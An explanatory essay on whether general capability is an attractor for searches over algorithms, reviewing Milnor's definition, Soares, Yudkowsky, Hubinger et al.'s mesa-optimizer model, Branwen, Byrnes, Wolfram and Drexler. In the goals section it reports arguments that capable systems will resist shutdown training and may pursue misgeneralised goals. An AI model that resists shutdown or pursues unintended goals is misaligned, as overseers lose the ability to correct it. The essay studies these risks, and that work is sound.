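# Superintelligence as an Attractor in the Space of Possible Algorithms

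## What it means to call a kind of algorithm an attractor

An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs step by step. Natural selection built the algorithms that run on nerve cells, programmers write algorithms in code, and gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, produces them as long lists of numbers. All three are search processes that repeatedly change an algorithm and keep what scores better. People who think about the future of AI disagree about where such searches end. Some expect them to end at the same few powerful methods, which would make superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks) a natural endpoint. Others think the possibilities are so many and so varied that superintelligence is a rare outcome. The first group calls general capability an attractor, a term from the mathematics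 of systems that change over time. The term has a fairly exact meaning, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different parts of it.

### The space of algorithms

The space of algorithms is the set of all programs, or all settings of a network's weights, that a search could in principle produce. (A weight is a number that fixes how strongly one unit of a network acts on another.) The space is enormous even under tight limits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs exactly 1,000 bits long, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, though 1,000 bits holds only about 125 characters of text. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points to Rice's theorem, by which no single test can tell, for an arbitrary program, whether it has a non-trivial property such as being very intelligent. In practice, researchers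 run samples from the space and observe what they do.

Much of this vast space is repetition. Renaming a program's variables, or adding an instruction whose result nothing uses, changes the text but not the work the program does. Virus writers make such changes on purpose to obfuscate their code, which Yampolskiy describes as altering how the code looks while leaving the underlying algorithm alone. Networks have the same redundancy. If two hidden units in a layer are swapped along with their connections, the network still computes the same function, meaning it pairs every input with the same output. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent orderings. Two procedures that really do differ can also compute the same function. One program may sort a list by swapping neighbours until nothing is out of place, and another by splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them,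 but the sorted lists will be identical. Counting texts, counting procedures and counting functions therefore give three different totals.

The most important distinction for superintelligence is between general strategies and special-purpose rules. A general strategy is one procedure, such as learning, planning or search, that works across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Special-purpose rules are separate tricks that each work for a narrow range of cases. Multiplication is a small example of the difference. A table of all products of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and is always right within that range, but it has no entry for 100 × 3. Long multiplication takes a few lines to state and works for whole numbers of any size.

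### What each search selects on

Natural selection changes genomes by mutation and recombination and keeps those whose carriers leave more surviving offspring. It favours better thinking only through its effect on offspring, so a better memory spreads only where its benefits outweigh the extra food it requires. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error on a batch of training examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. It selects on that error, so a network that has memorised its examples and one that has learned the rule behind them can score equally well.

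Human engineers select designs by whatever they and their employers measure, such as test results, running costs or sales. They can also abandon a design altogether or copy a rival's, which the two blind searches cannot do. In present-day AI, one search sits inside another. People choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring rule, and gradient descent then sets the weights. When two companies' systems resemble each other, it is therefore hard to tell why, since training may have found the same solution twice or the engineers may have read the same papers.

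### The ball on the hills

In the space of algorithms, an attractor is a kind of algorithm at which a search process tends to end from many different starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given search ends there. The space can be pictured as a hilly landscape in which each spot is an algorithm and height is error, so lower ground is better. A ball placed on a slope rolls down until it rests on a valley floor. The floor is an attractor, and the ground from which balls roll down to it is its basin. A landscape can have many valleys, and according to the reference site MathWorld, one system can have several attractors, each with its own basin.

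Mathematicians took a while to agree on even this much. When Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, took up the question, the word had been in wide use for some twenty years without a settled definition. His proposal starts from a rule that moves every point of a space one step, applied again and again. A closed set of points counts as an attractor if it meets two conditions:

- The starting points whose paths close in on the set have positive measure, so that a start chosen at random has some real chance of being among them.
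- No smaller closed set attracts the same starting points, give or take a collection of measure zero.

Measure here generalises length, area and volume. It weights the points of a space to show how much of the space a set takes up. For algorithms, this weighting is the basis for calling a kind common or rare.

Two features of mathematical attractors are useful here. First, an attractor can be tiny. In systems that lose energy, for instance to friction, volumes shrink over time, and according to MathWorld the attractors have zero volume, even though the motion ends up there. Second, an attractor need not draw in every starting point, even among those close to it. One of Milnor's examples is the rule that replaces x by x² − c, with c about 1.4012. On a suitable interval, almost every starting point converges to a fine dust of separate points, but the exceptions lie arbitrarily close to every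 point of the interval.

An attractor also need not be stable, and Milnor deliberately left stability out of his definition. He describes a rule on a circle under which every starting point ends at one particular point, but a slight push to one side of that point leads all the way around the circle before returning to it. Likewise, a search might reach a general strategy from nearly every starting point and still lose it for a long time after a small disturbance.

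Comparing a search to a ball rolling over hills is misleading in two ways. First, a real landscape is fixed, but the surface a search moves over depends on the task. If the same network is trained to recognise birds instead of predicting text, the height of every point changes. Second, a ball obeys gravity, while each search moves by its own rules. Gradient descent with large steps can leap across a narrow valley that would have trapped a ball. Natural selection moves a whole population, and seldom crosses regions where the intermediate forms die young. An engineer can jump directly to a distant point. The same surface therefore has different basins under different searches, so an algorithm's basin is defined only for a particular search and task.

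### A million programs

Suppose the space holds 1,000,000 programs, of which 10 are general. A local search compares the current program with all those that differ from it in one instruction, moves to the best of them if it scores higher, and repeats this until none does. Suppose the search ends at a general program from 400,000 of the possible starting points. Then only 1 in 100,000 programs is general, but 40% of searches end at one. On average, 40,000 starting points lead to each general program.

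The odds depend on the set-up. Someone who ignores the slopes and keeps the best of 1,000 randomly drawn programs will find a general one about 1% of the time. If the million programs compute only 5,000 different functions, and all 10 general programs compute the same one, then 1 in 5,000 functions is general, compared with 1 in 100,000 programs. The 40% figure assumes that every starting point is equally likely. If engineers always begin among the other 600,000 programs, they will never reach a general one, however often they try. A search may also favor functions with short descriptions, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias, which would change the odds too.

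So the statement "general intelligence is rare in the space of algorithms" has no meaning until somebody names a measure, and it has no bearing on what anyone will build until somebody also names a search process. Milnor remarked that it hardly mattered which measure one used, since he mostly needed to tell zero from more than zero. But here the argument is over whether the share is 40% or 0.04%, and the answer depends mostly on the choice of measure.

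### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls general intelligence an attractor may be asserting any of these:

1. A general strategy exists somewhere in the space.
2. A search process can reach it.
3. The search reaches it from most starting points.
4. The pull continues beyond the first general strategy, all the way to superintelligence.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for an earlier claim does not establish a later one. A solution can exist without being reachable by local improvement. A combination lock, for example, has exactly one setting that opens it, but a near miss is no better than any other wrong setting, so small changes cannot guide a search towards the right one. The existence of human beings shows that natural selection reached a general strategy at least once, but not how many other starts would have failed. In the million-program example, the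 search reaches the general programs from only 40% of starting points. They could still be by far the most common outcome if the remaining 600,000 starts scatter among thousands of separate dead ends.

That example doesn't bear on superintelligence either, since the 10 programs might be general and mediocre. Yampolskiy describes a case where self-improvement levels off, in which a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The point where it settles is an attractor, even though the process that led there is not an explosion.

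Saying that two searches end "at the same place" is also ambiguous. They may converge in behaviour (the same outputs), in representation (the same internal encoding of the world) or in mechanism (the same internal procedure). For example, two people who can both name the weekday of any date this century agree in behaviour. If both think of the weekdays as the numbers 0 to 6, they also agree in representation. But their mechanisms may still differ. One may count the days from a known date and take the remainder after dividing by seven, while the other has memorised the weekday on which each month begins and counts on from there. Agreement in behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different procedures can produce the same right answers. The attractor argument needs something closer to agreement in mechanism, or at least needs the various mechanisms all to be general.

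### Earlier pictures of a space of minds

The idea of mapping possible minds is older than the talk of attractors. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist, published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984. In the passages that Philip Ball quotes in *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman rejected a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected a space with many discontinuities and "not two but many extremes", and proposed to chart it by what different systems can and cannot do, starting with devices as simple as thermostats. Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, uses the phrase to cover extraterrestrial minds as well, and minds that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy took the idea more literally in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), which equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them.

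In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew a much-copied map of possible minds. Humanity is a tiny dot surrounded by transhuman minds, then posthuman minds, then minds in general. All of these lie within a larger space of optimisation processes, with natural selection in its earliest form near the bottom. Yudkowsky argued against generalising about all minds. Among minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim that all minds do X has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that some mind does X has as many chances to be true. This is a good warning against assuming that an artificial mind must resemble a human one, but counting possible minds doesn't show which of them a search would produce. At most, the count supports the claim that a general strategy exists.

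Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) likewise put humanity in a small, tight cluster, and added two axes, intelligence and final goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom noted that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

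These maps show what could exist but not how systems move through the space. Yampolskiy added movement in 2015 when he conjectured that all self-improving systems that attempt superintelligence converge on one software architecture, whatever their starting design. He noted that the conjecture could fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if many equally short programs share the maximum, or if the systems are specialised for different environments. He also thought it likely that the stable attractors include minds below and above the human level, and that exactly human ability is rare among them. He presented the conjecture as an intuition from a thought experiment, so it is only weak evidence that such systems converge.

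A system's goals can also change. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats a system's final goal as a path through a space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the path could settle at most goals. If there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, it could settle at only one. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of goals where it could settle, each with its own basin, and the task would be to start the system in a good one. The pull toward capability in the attractor argument does not determine the system's goal.

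### Why the question bears on catastrophic risk

Developers can reach an attractor without aiming at it. If general capability has a wide basin, as the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares argues, then a company that wants only lower error at predicting text, or a better coding assistant, may end up with a general strategy attached to a goal that nobody chose. Competitors that start elsewhere may end up there too, so one company's restraint would do little to prevent it. If the basin is narrow, somebody has to steer for it, and choosing not to is a workable precaution. Even a wide basin would describe only what happens by default, and developers shape the basin when they choose the task and the search. Stephen Omohundro, whom Bostrom quotes, similarly defined the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

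## The case that general capability is an attractor

The most compact statement of this view comes from Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, and he wrote the post to explain why he expects AI systems to become very capable without keeping the goals their developers tried to give them. The part about capability takes up only a few sentences. It has four steps:

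1. Many different training settings teach an AI system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
2. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons.
3. Good capabilities therefore form "something like an attractor well", and a system will slide into it if people push it far enough.
4. The well has a free parameter, the goal that the system pursues. No comparable pull draws that goal toward the one its developers wanted.

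Soares compares the structure in the second step to arithmetic. If four people pool their bags of apples and divide them between two of the four, the result follows from the same few laws that apply to coins or sheep. Someone who practised on enough such cases could learn the laws and then apply them to goods they had never counted before.

Soares calls the slide into the well a "sharp left turn", the point at which a system starts to work really well in fields far from its training. This doesn't require the system to rewrite its own code or reach the bottom of the well. He notes that humans are much better than chimpanzees at a huge range of skills but still reason rather badly by an absolute standard. So he is claiming that the well is wide and that it goes deeper than the human level. He is open about summarising his position more than arguing for it, and the support for each step has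 to come from elsewhere, mostly from people who share his conclusion.

### Why different training would teach the same lessons

The first step relies on the fact that the same events prove a prediction right or wrong, whoever makes it. Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argues that questions such as what the environment is like, and how to find out, have something like a single answer, or a single bucket of answers. When a system holds a false belief, its predictions fail and, in his words, "reality hits back." If the system forms beliefs in a faulty way, its predictions keep failing, and gradient descent changes the weights responsible.

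In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a chapter of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome. Developers can score predictions objectively, but they have to choose the score carefully. Suppose the sky is blue on eight days out of ten and grey on the other two, and a system earns points equal to the probability it gave to the colour that turned up. An honest forecast of 80% blue earns an average of 0.68 points a day, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.8, so this score rewards overconfidence. Using the logarithm of that probability as the score fixes this. The honest forecast then averages −0.50, a forecast of 90% averages −0.54, and a forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty on the first grey day. Developers train language models on a logarithmic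 score like this one. As systems with the same information get better at predicting under this score, they will tend toward the same probabilities.

The pull toward general capability may also extend beyond prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictions take work. A physicist who wants a better theory has to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. A company that trains a system only to predict might therefore end up with a system that plans.

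But all this shows only that behaviour converges, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the same chapter that the internal workings can differ widely. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate, better than any individual can, but they see little in common in how the market, Stockfish and a human brain work. They compare the word "intelligence" to the word "engine", which covers rockets, electric motors and the muscles of a hamster in a wheel. Two systems could therefore make equally good predictions about everything in their training and still differ a lot in what they could do elsewhere. The argument needs its second step to rule that out.

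### The simple core

Yudkowsky holds that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work. He argues that without it, there would be many unrelated special-purpose solutions and no general intelligence. He links the core to highly ordered environments, where a pattern that holds in one place is likely to hold in another. In pure noise, no method of thinking would do better than any other.

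The main evidence is the human case. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another chapter of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that more or less the same genes built the brains of the people who chipped handaxes and the people who designed nuclear reactors. They allow that a language model may have no short explanation, because the machinery behind any one behaviour could be in a thousand places in the network. They answer that a burning log is just as messy up close, and chemists still understand fire. On this view, the core is a pattern in what successful systems do, which is a weaker claim than that they all run the same short program.

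Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, goes further and treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. Two comparisons make this sound less odd. The first is with Turing completeness. A programming language is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, its programs can carry out any computation that any computer can. A few simple instructions are enough to meet this standard, but a language that falls just short can't do so however much memory it has. So at least one important ability is all or nothing. The second comparison is with probability theory, which shows that mathematics sometimes allows only one way to do a task. A short list of reasonable demands on consistent reasoning leads to the standard rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly from limited information has to follow those rules in some form.

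Ruthenis then argues that the same is true of acting in the world. An agent is smaller than its world, so it has to work with summaries, such as treating a mass of traders as a market. Each level of summary has its own rules, as narrative has rules that have little to do with those of grammar, and nobody can list all the levels in advance. An agent that can cope anywhere must therefore be able to model anything, as humans do in Ruthenis's view.

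The comparisons show that such thresholds are possible, but not that intelligence has one. Neither comparison applies easily to intelligence. Turing completeness doesn't make a system competent. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is Turing-complete, but it solves nothing until somebody arranges the cells. The rules of probability determine which beliefs are consistent with each other, but not how to compute them in time to be useful. Many different shortcuts could approximate the same rules, and a real mind may consist mostly of shortcuts.

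Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, looks for the core in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated over about 100 million similar units, which begins in a random state and learns everything from vision to running a company. The algorithm has to be fairly simple because the genome that specifies it is rather small. Byrnes calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and admits that nobody knows how it works. He guesses that once researchers find it, a human-level system will need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training, and about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. One reader objected that he was using the brain, which is messier than a language model, to argue for something simpler than a language model. Byrnes could answer that the learning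 algorithm may be simple even if what it learns is a mess, but the algorithm's length remains a guess until someone can write it down.

### Why a search would move toward it

Even if a simple core exists, training might not find it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason why training might lead to general methods. The paper examines when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches through options, for example by comparing plans and picking the best one. There are two ways to find a good action. Training can tune the network's responses in advance, or the network can work out a response when it meets the case.

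Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.) Picking one policy out of 1,024, for instance, takes 10 bits. Their model has four quantities:

- P is the total number of bits that training can spend.
- N is the number of instances of the task, each of which needs a completely different policy.
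- x is the number of bits of optimisation that the learned algorithm does for itself on whichever instance it meets.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce an algorithm capable of doing x.

After paying f(x), training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning and has to spread them over N instances, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The learned algorithm can put all of its x bits into the instance in front of it, and do so again on the next one. The total for each instance is therefore

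(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. One more bit of x adds 1 to the total, and it takes away the cost of that bit divided by N. So the extra bit is worth having as long as it costs less than N. The more varied the environment, the more it pays to build an algorithm that works things out for itself.

Suppose f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The penalty for a small increase in x is then 2x per bit, and training should raise x until 2x = N, or x = N/2.

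| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 instances, the learned algorithm does about 0.5% of the optimisation and hardly improves the result. With 100 it does 40%, and with 200 it does all of it. More instances can't raise x further, because training has no optimisation left to allocate.

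Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most important assumption is that f does not depend on N. They defend this by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, which is very close to assuming the simple core. If every new instance needed its own way of searching, f might be N times x² instead, and the best x would then be ½ however large N became. So the formula explains how variety would push a search toward a general method if one method works everywhere, but it gives no independent reason to think that one does.

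The model also leaves out two factors that favour different kinds of algorithm. A search that prefers short descriptions would favour general methods. In an example from the same work, a network must solve one long maze. A list of every turn could take more space than a program that solves any maze, so training on a single maze might produce a general maze-solver. A penalty on running time would favour special-purpose rules, since ready-made responses are quicker than comparing plans. According to the same work, a network of tuned rules was the more likely result for many of the models of 2019, whose developers spent far more computation on training than on running them.

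Planning may also be hard to reach by small improvements, since half a planner may be no better than none. The formula can capture part of this difficulty with a fixed requirement of, say, 1,000 bits for any x above zero. With 10 instances, the best planner then totals 902.5, worse than the 1,000 from tuning alone, and planning beats tuning alone only from 64 instances upward. The formula does not cover whether small steps can produce a useful planner at all.

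### Scale as the route

If variety favors general methods, developers might get them just by training large networks on very varied data. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) argues that intelligence is simple neural units and simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. Branwen wrote the essay in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet. Even so, it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability nobody had designed into it.

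Branwen's suggested explanation is that a large network contains a vast number of overlapping sub-models, and the ones that memorise examples form first because they are the easiest to learn. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, so as the examples pile up, the table of memorised sums grows too large. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that does addition. The same thing can then happen with tasks. A huge body of text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately becomes wasteful, and a general method for picking up tasks does better.

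Other experiments are consistent with this. Branwen cites game-playing agents that, when trained on hundreds of levels, learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at DeepMind, found that networks with memory learned how to learn when his team trained them by reinforcement on a series of related tasks, regardless of architecture. "You can't avoid this happening," he said. This result comes about as close as any here to showing that general capability is an attractor. But the tasks were related, and being able to learn tasks like those in the training data is much less than being able to learn any task.

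Ruthenis and Byrnes both doubt that scaling language models leads to the core. In Ruthenis's example, a model is told that a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", equals −1, and it correctly works out 3 plus vulpnftj. Ruthenis's explanation is that the model puts the name and the number into a module for equations that it formed during training, and that it has modules for practically every kind of problem people write about but can't build a new one. Byrnes expects language models never to reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them.

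So people who agree that the attractor exists disagree about whether the main research programme in AI lies inside its basin. This makes the view hard to test as a whole. If language models become fully general, Branwen will have been right about them, and if they stall, Byrnes will have been right, but both could go on believing in the attractor in either case.

### The goal as a free parameter

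The fourth step is why people who hold this view are alarmed by it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Two generals on opposite sides of a war may have the same skills and agree about the terrain, but they will still want different outcomes. Some ways of steering are better than others, as with driving a car, but driving well doesn't determine where the driver should go.

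They support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that an agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and determines how the agent trades them off. Evidence can correct the probabilities. The theorem requires the utilities to be consistent with one another but doesn't restrict which outcomes get high utilities.

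Training puts pressure on goals only where a wrong goal lowers the score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and training doesn't favor either goal because both earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate just as skilfully to the wrong place. Yudkowsky draws this contrast between skill and goals more generally, arguing that nothing in the environment "hits back" at a goal that fits all the training cases but goes wrong outside them.

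Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, so Soares expects training that taught a system to accept being shut down to fail as the system becomes more generally capable. Yudkowsky compares such training to teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might follow the exception on familiar problems, but probably not on new ones. Goals are therefore not an entirely free parameter, because the structure that makes a system capable would also work against goals that include deferring to people.

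This part of the argument assumes that skill at finding things out and skill at pursuing goals develop together. One reader of Soares's post replied that both may draw on the same underlying structure, but that mass and energy are also fundamentally the same thing, and people who can harness enormous amounts of energy still can't turn it into useful amounts of matter. Systems might likewise become superhuman scientists long before they pursue goals coherently enough to resist being switched off. The attractor view needs to answer this objection, and a simple core answers it only if both skills share that core and a search acquires them at about the same rate.

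### What the view predicts

Soares admits that his model has an "inconvenient property": most of the evidence he would expect as an early warning is evidence that people already have. He does name two things that could change his mind. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines the model, and the other is seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability without any sharp left turn, although he can't specify the thresholds in advance. The wider set of arguments is easier to test. It supports several predictions that someone who thinks the space of algorithms is large and has no centre would have no reason to make:

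- As the training tasks become more varied, networks will at some point switch from special-purpose rules to a general procedure, and researchers who look inside them will be able to find it. On the rival view, more variety mostly produces more rules.
- Searches that differ in their data, architecture and starting point will become more alike in mechanism as they become more capable. If the space has no centre, systems can give the same answers and have little in common inside.
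- Skill will carry over to fields in which nobody trained it, and at some stage it will do so quickly and in many fields at once. The rival view leads one to expect patchy progress, with fresh data or engineering for each new field.
- General reasoners will match able human scientists across all the work of a hard science before narrow systems do. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes this prediction explicitly, while suspecting that a narrow system could do it in principle.
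- A far cheaper design than today's language models, with a short description and a modest need for computing power, will turn out to learn as broadly as a person does. This one comes from Byrnes, and Branwen's version of the view can do without it.
- When systems meet unfamiliar situations, their skills will hold up more often than the goals their developers trained into them. If neither skills nor goals had an attractor, both should fail about equally often.

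## The case that the space is large and has no single centre

People who doubt that general capability is an attractor do so for independent reasons, and some of them disagree with one another. Stephen Wolfram thinks training settles on whatever messy computation happens to work. Eric Drexler expects AI to surpass people at practically everything, but through many limited systems instead of one general mind. Robin Hanson thinks competence consists mostly of accumulated detail, so a simple core would contribute little. Yann LeCun and others deny that "general intelligence" names anything a search could converge on.

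### Wolfram's evolved programs

Wolfram, a physicist who designs mathematical software, has searched spaces of small programs. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), he began with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three colours allow 27 different neighbourhoods, so a rule is a list of 27 outcomes, and there are 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion. Wolfram wanted a rule under which a single coloured cell would grow into a pattern that lasted exactly 40 steps and then died out.

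Wolfram's search was a simple version of natural selection. It changed one of the 27 outcomes at random, discarded the change if it took the lifetime further from 40, and repeated this until the lifetime was 40. Runs with other random changes also reached 40, but by different routes and with different rules. Wolfram judged that nearly every solution used a different idea, and that none had a clear mechanism like one an engineer would build, such as a counter that counts down from 40.

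Wolfram then let each cell follow a different rule at each step, chosen here from two options, in what he calls a rule array. The pattern had to last exactly 50 steps. A simple solution exists because a lone black cell survives indefinitely under one rule and dies under the other, so it is enough to use the first rule everywhere except at the cell's position when it must die. Mutation usually missed this solution and found an array in which a complicated pattern happened to die at the right step. One likely reason is that Wolfram kept every change that did no harm, so irrelevant changes accumulated and moved the search away from simple arrays.

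Rule arrays can also learn. Wolfram trained an array to compute a function that jumps between fixed levels. The position of a black cell in the top row encoded the input, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row encoded the output. After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to computing the function. Different sequences of mutations produced different arrays, and nearly all of them computed the function accurately.

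Wolfram's explanation is computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome can be learned only by running them. Even very simple programs can be irreducible, and their behaviour is so varied that a search nearly always has a helpful change available. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the wall stands but its pattern comes from the stones rather than an overall plan.

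One of his results complicates the search for a simple core of intelligence. He could understand the arrays he built by ordinary engineering methods, but they were considerably larger than the smallest arrays that did the same job, and larger than the ones he found by mutation. A search biased toward short descriptions might therefore find a core that is short but hard for researchers to understand.

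Two other results in the same work count against Wolfram. The mutation search was wasteful (in one run with a 30-step target it tried 1,705 changes and kept 780), so he also tested every possible single change at each step and made the best one. Starting from a uniform array, this method found a mechanical solution to a lifetime task, though a slow one. Such a solution had therefore been reachable, and mutation had missed it because of how it searches. On the function task, however, the same method got stuck from almost every starting point. In the other result, mutation found an array that reads in a description of any of eight logical functions and then applies that function. The search produced something general, on a very small scale, when the target required it.

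The main reply to these experiments is that their usual target did not require a general strategy. Finding a pattern that lasts 40 steps is one task in one setting, so a general strategy would have no advantage. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts almost no pull toward generality when tasks vary so little. Both sides can therefore accept Wolfram's results, which show that a search can succeed without finding a principle but leave open what happens when the tasks are many and varied.

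### Programs that compete

Wolfram came closer to testing this in *Games between Programs* (2026) by setting his programs against one another. The main game was matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two actions. The first player gains a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The players were finite state machines. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's latest move determines which state comes next. A machine with two states can be drawn in 64 ways, but only 22 of these behave differently. With three states, 5,832 drawings give 956 distinct machines.

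Among the 956 three-state machines, Wolfram found no strong link between the complexity of a machine's play and its average score. He measured complexity by how far a computer could compress the record of that play. When cellular automata competed instead, the best ones tended to behave more simply than the rest.

Larger machines did do better. Wolfram evolved a ten-state machine by random mutation until it beat all 22 two-state machines in the long run. It won by settling into different subsets of its states depending on the opponent, with each subset suited to the opponents that led it there. He then tried it against all 956 three-state machines, none of which had been used in evolving it.

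| Player | Opponents | Average score per round | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.151 | 58% |
| Best three-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.593 | 80% |
| Evolved four-state machine | All two-state machines | 0.62 | 81% |
| Evolved ten-state machine | All two-state machines | 1 | 100% |
| The same ten-state machine | All three-state machines | 0.603 | 80% |

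This is evidence that a search faced with varied opponents can build a collection of special-purpose rules, and that the collection can carry over to many new opponents. Wolfram's explanation for each failure is that the machine had no part suited to that opponent.

But the machine was too small to hold a general strategy. Ten states can store about 3.3 bits of memory, and recording which of 956 opponents it faces takes about 9.9 bits. A player that worked out how its opponent behaved and then computed a reply would need far more memory. Wolfram also tried Turing machines, which can write on an unlimited tape, but only ones with one or two states. A fairer test would use players with enough memory to learn, and so many opponents that a special part for each would take more memory than learning does.

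Matching pennies is also an odd game for this purpose. Any player that follows a fixed procedure loses to an opponent that contains a copy of it and can predict its next move, so no such player can beat all the others. When Wolfram let two four-state machines evolve against each other, the lead went back and forth and both wandered through the space of machines without settling. Much of what a scientist learns about does not change in response to being studied. Water's boiling point, for example, stays the same after someone measures it. Yudkowsky's argument that the world corrects false beliefs relies on this stability, which a contest between predictors lacks.

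### Wolfram and Yudkowsky on goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram discussed AI risk for four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) in November 2024. According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because its goals may diverge from human values, and Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears. One blogger, in *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), thought that they found common ground only in the fourth hour. Much of the conversation before then went on tangents.

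In another listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram considered how accidental quirks of training might lead to unwanted behaviour later, and ended up willing to suppose that an AI system would have at least one unintended goal. But he didn't share the intuition that a very capable system with an arbitrary goal would be deadly. He compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some role in its environment.

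So Wolfram was willing to assume that a system could have any goal, and disputed only how much harm a random one would do. The shells are a weak analogy for this, because no mollusc is so much more capable than the others that it can take over the seabed. Yudkowsky worries about a system with that kind of advantage, which would benefit from more resources whatever its goal. Wolfram's own theory isn't very reassuring either. He argues that developers who want to guarantee in advance what a system will do have to give up much of its computing power, and few companies are likely to choose to do that.

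### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a way to get superintelligent capability without a wide-ranging goal. It starts from how people develop AI. They choose a task, collect data, train a system, test it and put it to work. AI can take over each of these steps, so development could keep accelerating without any one system rewriting its own code. Each product would be a service with a limited budget and a defined job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Generality would come from the ability to develop a new service whenever somebody needed one. Together, the services could far exceed people at practically all cognitive tasks, and so meet the definition of superintelligence, though none of them would have a goal beyond its own job.

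Drexler can therefore accept a strong pull toward superhuman ability. He disputes that the ability has to take the form of a single agent.

The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues shows what his proposal has to overcome. Suppose again that an algorithm able to do x bits of optimisation for itself takes x² bits of training, and that there are 200 kinds of task and 10,000 bits of training available. One system trained on everything reaches a total of 100 bits per task. Twenty services that handle ten tasks each, and split the same amount of training equally, reach 52.5. With 200,000 bits of training, the single system reaches 1,050 and the services 1,002.5. The single system is ahead both times, because the training it puts into a better general method helps with all 200 tasks, but its lead shrinks from about 90% to about 5%. If training is plentiful, other considerations could easily decide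 between the two, such as how cheap a service is to run and whether a customer can test it properly.

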